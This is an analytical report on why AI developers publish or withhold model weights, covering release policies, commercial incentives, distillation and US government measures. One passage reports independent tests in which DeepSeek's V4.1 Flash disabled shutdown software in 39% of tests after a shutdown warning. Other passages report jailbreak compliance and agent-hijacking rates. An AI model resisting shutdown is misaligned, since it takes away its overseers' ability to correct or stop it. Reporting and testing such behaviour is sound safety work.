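Eleven of the twelve policies call for guarding weights against theft. Three of those eleven, from Nvidia and the smaller developers Cohere and Magic, set no conditions for halting a deployment. Nvidia's policy also sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so it gives little indication of which models the company would refuse to publish. A rule against theft does not stop a company from publishing its own weights, but if a model is too dangerous to let criminals steal, a consistent company would also withhold its weights, because publishing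 them would give the same criminals a copy.

In September 2026, Google raised its security level for three kinds of dangerous ability and began tracking abilities that fall just short of its red lines (Rijo, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, 2026). Its 2025 policy measured how much a model helps with biological and other weapons compared with a world without generative AI. An equally capable open model from Moonshot would therefore not lower the danger rating of a Google model, whereas under DeepSeek's baseline it could move a model from L2 to L1.

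Google publishes the weights of only its smaller models, so it has not had to apply an implied condition to its best one. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes the open models as "lightweight", though they use the same technology as Gemini. On 30 September, Google kept Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being on safety grounds, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that hesitates to let the public use a model through its own service is unlikely to publish the model's weights.

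Starting in September 2026, Google was to move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to its public policy and government relations division, as Darth Sahara reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). This separates them from the people who build the models, which may make it easier to give bad news. It also places them among colleagues whose job is to present Google well to governments.

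xAI's policy is looser in its wording. METR quotes it as setting out thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and it has no conditions for halting development. It relies heavily on numerical test scores, which outsiders can check more easily than a committee's judgement if xAI publishes them.

### Whether the policies predict what companies do

At first sight, a developer's release conditions predict very well whether it withholds its weights. METR found conditions for halting a deployment in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and a year later all five withhold the weights of their best models. None of the six developers that publish theirs had such a condition in December 2025. Nvidia's policy lacked one, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and Xiaomi were not on METR's list. Among the twelve leading developers whose practice is clear, Alibaba is the only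 exception, because it withholds Qwen4-Max but has no known policy.

The policies probably did not cause the withholding, though. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already withholding the weights of their best models when companies began to publish these policies in September 2023. A company that already sells access to closed models gives up very little by adopting a strict policy against publishing dangerous ones. Meta published Llama 4 while its policy had a condition for halting deployment, so such a condition need not stop a company from publishing a model it considers safe.

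Chinese developers became more cautious about releasing their models' weights in the autumn of 2026, though no known policy required it. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. These steps followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical systems. Tencent also had two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, assess Hy4 before it published the weights, according to Báo Mới. In August, Z.ai had warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, which gave at least some defenders a head start.

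It is hard to say how much hacking ability the companies removed. Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose computing tasks draw on some of the same skills. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, thinks removing material on cyberattacks from the training data is a good compromise but admits that no current method eliminates the risk.

Companies can also break their own rules by accident, as Microsoft did when it published WizardLM 2 without a required safety test.

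### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once promised in its policy to halt the development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, which was a more demanding commitment than any rule about weights. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

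A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But Anthropic presumably expected to have rivals when it made the promise, and it withdrew the promise as competition intensified. A forecast of Anthropic's behaviour based on the earlier version would have been wrong about what the company was willing to commit to.

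The change did not make Anthropic more likely to publish weights. Anthropic would lose customers if it paused development, whereas withholding weights protects its sales. The case suggests a voluntary promise is most reliable when the company would have behaved the same way without it. By that standard, DeepSeek's promise is less reliable, because it becomes strict only when DeepSeek reaches the frontier, which is when publishing would bring the company the most attention.

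A company may also do more than its policy requires. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model nine months after it dropped the pledge to pause. 刘 reports that OpenAI also paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. Dropping a promise therefore suggests that a company wants more freedom, but it is weaker evidence of how the company will use that freedom.

METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it. A company covered by the law would therefore take a legal risk if it ignored its own release condition, but it could still rewrite the condition first, as Anthropic rewrote its policy.

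### How rarely Chinese developers publish safety results

A release condition depends on good safety testing, but outsiders seldom see the tests for Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine models, or 1.1%, had results available by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813.

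SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model, so a company's general statement that it had tested its models for safety did not qualify. Arab48 adds that SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A developer that released a model in ten sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest would therefore score 10%. The total also includes 116 research models, some of which few people would expect to be dangerous. For these reasons, the 3.6% figure understates disclosure for the models that matter most. SemiAnalysis warns against using the figures to rank companies by safety, and companies may have run tests they did not publish.

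It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and loss of control. Concordia has since assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro in all three areas, but it published the assessment three months after the model's release.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, whose record is uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed xAI and Meta in the same group as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, well behind the three leading companies. All five had major gaps in their risk disclosures and safety frameworks. The index appeared before Meta replaced its framework and DeepSeek published its policy.

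Outsiders can fill some of the gap without a developer's help. In October 2026, Fangcun AI ran 34 safety tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through the public service, with no funding or special access from the company. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Such tests can reveal when a developer overstates how safely a model behaves. However, they start only once the model is available, so they cannot replace the results DeepSeek's committee would need before deciding whether to publish the weights.

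## Whether commercial interest favours release or secrecy

Publishing weights is most profitable for companies that earn their money from something other than access to their models, such as chips, cloud computing or advertising, and least profitable for those that depend on subscriptions and usage fees. Nvidia therefore has a commercial reason to publish and Anthropic has one to withhold, regardless of their safety policies. Companies in between, such as Meta and Alibaba, now publish some models and sell access to others.

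### What publishing does to the price

A company that publishes its weights loses control of the price. Anyone with enough machines can offer the model as a service, so hosts undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of the computing. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured the effect on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosts. Weighted by usage, open-weight models there cost about 84% less than closed ones, a gap Nagle and Yue attribute to competition among hosts. Closed models still handled 80% of the tokens and, at roughly six times the price, earned more than 95% of the revenue.

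Customers have since moved towards open models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. In a June 2026 count by the investor Tunguz, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens. But total usage grew so fast that the four companies' weekly volume still rose nearly fortyfold. If closed models still cost six times as much per token as open ones, their 31% share in Tunguz's count would bring in about 73% of the money. OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market in 2025, and its users can switch models unusually easily, so its figures probably exaggerate how much business closed models have lost.

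Taboga argues that customers pay for a service, of which the weights are only one part. They also want speed, reliability, legal guarantees and tools such as Claude Code, and they dislike the work of switching models. This argument should reassure Anthropic more about Moonshot publishing Kimi's weights than about publishing its own. A customer that has spent months fitting its software to Claude would have to redo a lot of that work to switch to Kimi, but very little to switch to another host running Claude.

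### Which companies gain from publishing

Nvidia has the simplest reason to publish, because people who run open-weight models need chips. It has released its Nemotron models and, for some of them, the training data and recipes. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 seemed to show that a good model needed far fewer chips and investors feared that open models would hurt Nvidia. But people used much more AI as it got cheaper. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier.

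Meta's main business is advertising, which brings in $59.36 billion a quarter, according to PPC Land (2026). A better model can improve Meta's apps even if competitors have it too. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). The computing for the largest Llama 3.1 model cost about $170 million, according to an estimate that Taboga cites, or about six hours of Meta's advertising revenue at the 2026 rate.

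*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) finds the same tendency across many companies. For-profit organisations were 14–18% less likely to publish a model, but large technology companies were 20% more likely to do so than other for-profit companies, other things being equal. Google is the obvious exception, since it withholds Gemini's weights despite having advertising, a cloud business and its own chips. A company with another business can afford to publish its models, but it may still earn more by selling access.

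A start-up behind the frontier has less to lose, because few customers will pay much for a second-rate model. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, describe the choice as a game between a developer and a specialist firm that adapts its model. The developer picks an openness level ω on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully open, and receives this share of the revenue:

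εω + δ(1 − ω)

In this game, if the developer gains 10% from a reputation for openness and can negotiate a 50% cut for licensing, a half-open model earns it 30%. A more open model is also cheaper for the specialist to improve, which increases the revenue they share. This helps a weak model a lot, but a strong one can sell without the specialist's improvements. The developer therefore generally prefers to stay closed as its starting model gets better, even if a reputation for openness is worth more. Apart from lower hosting costs, reputation is the developer's only direct reward for openness in the game, so the result applies better to a start-up than to Nvidia.

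Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 although the model was close to the frontier, which the game does not predict. One reason may be that Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted the model. Taboga reports that a lack of capacity forced it to stop accepting new subscriptions within days of K3's launch. A company loses nothing when another host serves a customer it would have turned away. Some foreign customers would also never send their data to a Chinese company, for fear of China's data-access laws, but might use its weights on a host they trust. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, a hundred times its annual recurring revenue, so the investor attention a release brings could easily be worth more than some lost hosting fees.

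Publishing can also make a model the standard that others build on. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. Programmers who already know how Qwen behaves have a reason to choose the next version, and Alibaba charges for hosting it. Meta benefited similarly from Llama. *Open Sourcing GPTs* found that research activity among language-model researchers increased significantly after Meta released Llama, and Meta could use the published results for free.

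Some companies may hope to weaken a rival's paid product by releasing weights, but there is little evidence that this works against the leaders. Taboga compared share prices around Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35.1% and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17.1%. Futures linked to OpenAI fell 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic fell 1.8%, while Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI models, barely moved. The largest falls were at two smaller companies that sell similar models and publish weights themselves. Taboga warns that other news also moved prices that week. Moonshot had only promised the weights at that point, so investors may have been reacting more to a strong new competitor than to the model's openness.

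### What a company protects by withholding

A company that relies on subscription revenue has to recover its training costs from its users. Taboga cites estimates of $79 million for the computing used to train GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's first Gemini Ultra. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on R1 and the model it was built on, though that excludes earlier research and others have questioned the figure. If the figure is roughly right, DeepSeek could give its model away much more easily than OpenAI could.

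Closed developers can also charge far more. At launch, DeepSeek's R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. The gap was smaller between Moonshot's Kimi K3, at $15, and Anthropic's Fable 5, at $50. Moonshot set K3's price itself, and competition among hosts may lower the price of the largest open models more slowly, because fewer hosts can run a model with K3's 2.8 trillion weights.

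A company that hosts its own model can use customers' questions, corrections and complaints to train the next version. It loses this data when customers run the model elsewhere. Meta's prices suggest how much the data is worth. Shopifreaks' *Meta discounts Muse Spark by about 95%* (2026) reports that customers normally pay $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, but only 10 and 20 cents if they let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers. On a million tokens of each, Meta gives up $5.20 of a $5.50 bill to get the data.

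Withholding weights also delays rivals. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that publishing a model "isn't giving away a massive advantage", as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* By August 2026 he thought even a two-month lead was very valuable. Meta had first charged for access to its models that July, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. His earlier argument that publishing would not undercut Meta's revenue therefore no longer held, at least for its newest models.

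### When release pays

Suppose a company sells access to its models and runs a large advertising business. Publishing a model's weights lets other hosts take some of its customers, but outside programmers improve the model and build tools for it, which makes the company's apps better and its advertising more profitable. The table gives the results, in millions of dollars, for a cheap model, an expensive one, and the expensive one a year later. Profit from hosting means fees minus the cost of running the model.

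| | Cheap model | Expensive model | Expensive model, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 100 | 1,000 | Already spent |
| Hosting profit if withheld | 80 | 1,300 | 50 |
| Hosting profit if published | 20 | 300 | 10 |
| Extra advertising profit if published | 90 | 400 | 100 |
| **Result if withheld** | **−20** | **+300** | **+50** |
| **Result if published** | **+10** | **−300** | **+110** |

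The company should publish the cheap model, because publishing it would lose $60 million in hosting profit but gain $90 million in advertising. It should withhold the expensive model, because publishing that one would lose $1 billion and gain only $400 million.

The training cost does not affect this comparison directly, because once the model is trained, the company has spent the money whether it publishes or not. Release therefore pays whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the lost hosting profit. As costs rise, the more profitable choice changes from release to secrecy, because a company will normally spend $1 billion only on a model that can earn much more from customers, while there is a limit to how much a better model can add to advertising. Costs also matter before training starts, because a company that had promised to publish the expensive model would expect to lose $300 million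 and so would not train it.

A year later, most of the paying customers have moved to newer models. The company now gives up only $40 million by publishing and gains $100 million. This matches what Meta did in October 2026, when it published a version of Muse Spark after starting to sell the stronger Muse Wonder.

Nvidia would lose little hosting profit by releasing a model's weights and would gain a lot elsewhere, so release is profitable for almost any model it is likely to build. Anthropic would gain almost no extra profit elsewhere, and releasing its best model would cost it most of its income. The more customers are willing to pay, the more it would lose.

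Alibaba resembles the invented company, except that it sells cloud computing instead of advertising. It publishes the weights of many Qwen models, which bring programmers to its cloud, and withholds those of Qwen4-Max, for which it can charge more. Commercial interest may not be its only reason for withholding weights, since it introduced its newest flagship without them after the Chinese government proposed limits on exporting hacking tools.

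Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 is harder to explain, because the company has no large second business and its shares had just lost a third of their value. It may share Moonshot's reasons or benefit from state support, and it may also expect little profit from hosting a model that trails Kimi K3. Whatever Z.ai's reasons, a company can keep publishing models for a while without profiting from them, as long as investors fund it.

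### Licences that make hosts pay

A licence can reduce the revenue a company loses by publishing a model's weights. Meta lets people download, alter and build on Muse Spark Open without a fee. But Financial Express reports that a company must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model if the company and its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $20 million over the past 12 months.

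In the invented example, suppose a licence like this let the company collect $700 million in fees from other hosts of the expensive model. Its hosting income after publication would be $1 billion instead of $300 million. It would make $400 million overall, compared with $300 million if it withheld the weights, so publishing would be the better choice on the day of launch. But the fees would raise the price of the service, so fewer people might use the model and the gain in advertising might be smaller.

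Meta's older Llama licence targeted a few giants by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse, as ConductAtlas explains. The new threshold covers most hosting companies of any size. Meta also restricts its more valuable model more tightly than the small Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone sell access, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Mistral's rule about hosts for Large 4 is similar to Meta's, while DeepSeek lets anyone host its models.

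A licence's commercial terms are easier to enforce than its safety terms. A criminal can ignore the terms in private, but a hosting company has to advertise, so Meta can identify and sue it. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) lists seven outside services that offered Muse Spark Open at launch, including Groq, Fireworks AI and Together AI. Some probably exceed the threshold and have signed agreements, but it is unclear what they pay. The licence does not seem to stop a large company from running the model on its own machines for its own staff, so Meta would still lose those customers.

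Xu and colleagues help explain why a company might combine some openness with a fee. In their economic model, a developer sells to a firm that builds an application, and a rival developer arrives later. The more the firm uses the first developer's AI model, the better it gets at adapting it. If this experience helps only a little, the developer makes its model fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the firm will leave. If experience helps more, the developer restricts openness to make switching harder. If it helps a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and makes its model partly open, because a firm that has learned the model well will stay.

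Anthropic, with its high prices and private weights, looks most like the second case. Meta's low prices and restricted licence resemble the third, although Xu and colleagues model a company trying to keep its customers, while Meta is trying to win customers from established rivals. Their definition of openness also includes documentation and tools, so their results are only a rough guide to whether a company will release a model's weights.

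### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, gives developers another reason to withhold weights. A rival that has the weights can generate as many answers as it likes, and the developer has no account to close. Withholding the weights makes distillation slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because rivals can still collect answers through the paid service.

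In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale. According to Taboga, Anthropic said the three companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they concentrated on coding, using tools and working through tasks independently. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data, and no court has ruled on the claims.

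Anthropic and OpenAI have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg disagreed in his essay for Meta, defending the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and arguing that America could not lead in open models without it. Someone could accept that principle and still object to the use of false accounts. His position also suits Meta, which has more to learn from the leaders' models than they have to learn from Meta's. Meta itself distilled its larger Muse Spark to train Muse Glimmer, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), and its licence lets others distil Muse Spark Open.

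Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that distillation can fully copy a model. One is that mistakes accumulate over a long task. If a copy has a probability ε of departing from what the original would have done at each step, the chance that it departs at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

If the copy has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it goes wrong in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks. The original learned through reinforcement learning to recover from its own mistakes, but the copy was trained only on the original's answers, so it has had little practice at recovering. His other reason is that developers hide or summarise the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which would be the most useful material to copy.

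Keeping Claude's weights private gave Anthropic only a short lead over Moonshot. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, which is the sort of work at which a distilled model should struggle. Either Moonshot relied heavily on Claude's answers, and distillation works better on long tasks than Taboga's argument suggests, or Moonshot nearly caught up without relying heavily on them.

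Distillation can make publishing more attractive to a company with another business. Suppose distilled rivals halve the invented company's hosting profit on the expensive model, from $1,300 million to $650 million. Publishing would then reduce hosting profit by another $350 million but bring in $400 million from advertising, so the company would do slightly better to publish, although it would lose money on the model either way. A company with no other business would still withhold the weights, since it would make $650 million in hosting profit by withholding them and $300 million by publishing. It would also have a reason to block suspicious accounts, hide more of the model's reasoning, or keep its best model for internal use, where rivals can't query it.

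## How the United States government has treated open-weight models since 2024

Since 2024 the United States government has neither barred any developer from publishing a model's weights nor required any developer to publish them. Joe Biden's administration monitored open-weight models and kept the option of restricting them later. Donald Trump's administration has encouraged American companies to publish model weights, mainly to keep the world from depending on Chinese models. Some of its officials, however, fear what open-weight models can do. Neither administration's policy has clearly changed whether a leading developer released the weights of its best model.

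### From monitoring to encouragement

In October 2023 President Biden told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and its agency NTIA published the resulting report on 30 July 2024. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three policies: restricting publication, monitoring open models while building the capacity to respond to problems, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommends monitoring, with officials collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on what they find, while keeping the option of restricting "certain classes of model weights" later.

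In 2024, NTIA advised the government against restricting open-weight models. Because this was only advice to the government, it placed no new duties on developers. In a fact sheet issued the same day, NTIA (2024) limited the advice to "currently available systems", so it was not a lasting endorsement of openness. The best open-weight model at the time was Llama 3.1.

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights, which if anything slightly favoured publication. Under Trump, the department dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

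Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA by treating open models as an asset in the contest with China. In the introduction, three senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, call the plan a "roadmap to victory" in the AI race. The administration reasoned that open models could become world standards as researchers and businesses built on them, and it wanted those models to be American. It promised to make computing power easier for start-ups and universities to get and to help small businesses adopt open models, but it left each company free to decide what to publish.

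The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to check whether Chinese models censor answers or repeat the Communist Party's views. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, mentioned this task in a letter to the commerce secretary.

### The argument from rivalry with China

The case for encouraging American open models begins with the popularity of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute reports that in the year to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. People who build on a Chinese model depend on a company that must obey Chinese law, and they may inherit the model's faults. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, even the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under common jailbreaks,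 compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to be tricked into following an attacker's hidden instructions. The institute concludes that American companies should publish models good enough to replace the Chinese ones.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same tests, so open weights do not explain the hijacking problem. The institute concedes there is no public evidence of the Chinese state planting a backdoor in a model, but a cautious hospital or water company might reasonably not want to wait for such evidence.

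This is a good argument for publishing strong American models but not for publishing the strongest ones, because an American model only has to beat the best Chinese open-weight model to replace it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI's best model scores about 62. If OpenAI published a model that scored 50, that model would lead the open-weight field, and OpenAI would still have one about 12 points better for its paying customers. Someone can therefore accept the argument and still expect every leading American company to withhold the weights of its best model.

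Rivalry with China can also be a reason to withhold weights, because anyone can download them once they are published, including Chinese developers and the Chinese army. In July 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot, a Chinese company, of improperly distilling American models (training its own models on their answers). An official who objects to that is unlikely to want American companies to publish the weights themselves, at least while their models are ahead of China's.

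Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States could develop safeguards that are hard to remove and spread them through its own open models. This might protect ordinary users, but an attacker would still choose whichever model was easiest to misuse. Hedlin's argument about diplomacy is more convincing. If the United States proposed safety rules for open models but had no models the rules would cover, China could dismiss the proposal as an attempt to cripple its industry. If both countries published strong models, each would give up something similar by accepting the rules.

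### Reviewing closed models and exempting open ones

Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in April 2026 pushed the administration towards testing new models before release. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order Trump issued on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government and "trusted partners" early access to a model. The National Security Agency would administer classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), writes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to require a licence to build or publish a model.

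On 4 August officials explained the details of the review to the leading companies in a closed meeting. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the review would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models were exempt, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

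The exemption may not last. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) describes it as applying "at least for now", and Xinhua reports that an exempt model could face review later if its abilities jumped. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how large a jump would trigger a review.

From a safety point of view, the exemption seems backwards, because testing before release matters most for a model its developer cannot recall. The best defence is that open models were well behind at hacking in August, and that a Chinese company would be unlikely to submit a model anyway. That defence will weaken as open models gain the abilities that alarmed officials in Mythos Preview.

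The exemption gives companies very little reason to publish weights. A developer could avoid a review by making its model open, but the review is voluntary, so it could also decline to take part. No company would give up the income from a leading closed model to escape a test lasting a few weeks.

### The split inside the administration

Some officials who worry about open-weight models object to Chinese companies, which they accuse of stealing American technology and spreading propaganda. Others fear that any sufficiently capable open model will help people attack computer systems. A policy against dangerous open models would also restrict Meta, while a policy against Chinese models would leave it free to publish and might win it customers.

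In August, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that American open models have a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after officials finished designing it, according to the Straits Times. But the newspaper also reports that some officials had considered restricting open-weight models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, shares the concern that Chinese models break American rules, and has proposed an independent regulator that would give companies a large say over safety reviews. That month, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the officials who lean against open weights do so mainly because of China and had not asked for a full ban.

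Most of what the US government has done or proposed on open-weight models follows from the concern about China. The table shows the main measures from 2026.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from the voluntary review, August | Nobody | None |
| Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative | The department | Promotes open-weight models |
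| China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | None directly |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department and its suppliers | None directly |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Section 1651 would ban the Defense Department from using models from listed Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from theirs, for instance by fine-tuning or distillation. The ban could extend to models from American companies such as Thinking Machines, if officials decided that training Inkling on Kimi data made it substantially derived from Moonshot's model.

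Both bills control only what the government buys, so Moonshot could keep publishing its weights, and an American start-up with no federal customers could keep using them. The bills would probably encourage some American companies to publish their own weights, because federal suppliers that now build on Chinese models would need a replacement.

Support for American open models also has limits. Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that in August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies.

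### CAISI's tests

NTIA's policy of monitoring only works if someone can test open models and officials act on the results. CAISI has done much of the testing, but the administration removed the center's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started in April 2026, and his successor resigned in July. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a report that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Trump's order.

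Whether or not that pause took effect, CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models the next month. Khanna complained that CAISI had dropped its findings on propaganda, the one subject the Action Plan had specifically directed it to examine in Chinese models.

CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten practical tasks that required it to write a program to exploit a software flaw.

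CAISI did not remove the model's refusals or retrain it, so its tests were less demanding than OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. CAISI acknowledges that its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The test of Kimi K3 was more notable as policy because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company. In another test, K3 did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average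 of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

Before Moonshot released K3's weights, the two institutes found that the model was better at hacking than any open model CAISI had tested by June, and that its safeguards permitted hacking. They did not advise for or against publication, and they had no power over Moonshot. An American developer in the same position could also have ignored the finding. According to the think-tank journal Just Security, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, can issue guidelines for testing but cannot make them binding.

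CAISI could gain more influence through government purchasing. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the government's purchasing agency evaluate models before federal offices buy them. A company that wants those sales would have a reason to fix the problems CAISI finds, whether its model is open or closed.

### The September accord and state laws

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, and none of its reported terms concerns publishing weights. Meta published Muse Spark Open 16 days later.

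California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers the publication of weights because it defines deploying a model as letting others use, modify or copy it. A large developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new frontier model, and must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It can publish any model that its own safety framework allows, and the law requires it to follow that framework.

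That last duty matters most for Meta, which has a framework and publishes weights. If Meta released a model that its framework required it to withhold, California could fine it up to $1 million for each violation. A public finding that Meta had broken its own safety rules might concern it more than the fine, which is small for a company of its size.

New York's legislature came closer to restricting open-weight releases. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it counted publishing weights as deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version that dropped the ban and was closer to California's law. That version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

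### Whether government positions changed any release

Several developers made decisions about releases soon after the government took a position, but the timing is usually misleading.

| Government act | What a developer did next | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| NTIA advises against restrictions, July 2024 | Meta published Llama 4 in April 2025 | Weak: Meta had published Llama 3.1 a week before the advice |
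| Action Plan encourages open models, July 2025 | OpenAI published gpt-oss 13 days later | Weak: OpenAI had announced it in March |
| Commerce restricts foreign access to two Claude models, June 2026 | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone | Strong, but the weights were already private |
| CAISI reports on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot published the weights | None |
| Review exempts open models, August 2026 | Meta published Muse Glimmer six days later | Weak: Axios had reported Meta's plans in April |

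The Action Plan was the clearest official statement in favour of open models, so it is the best test of whether government encouragement affects what companies release. A week after it appeared, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, and Meta's next major model was closed. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss but withheld those of GPT-5 the same week. These decisions suggest that official encouragement in the summer of 2025 had little influence on whether companies published the weights of their best models.

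The Commerce Department's directive, which led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is the only government action shown to have made a developer close off a model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States. The government can therefore make a company close off a hosted model within days, but the same order would not have worked on published weights.

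Companies also use the government's arguments to promote decisions they may have made for other reasons. Meta advertised Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, which fits the Action Plan, but Meta had its own commercial reasons for releasing it.

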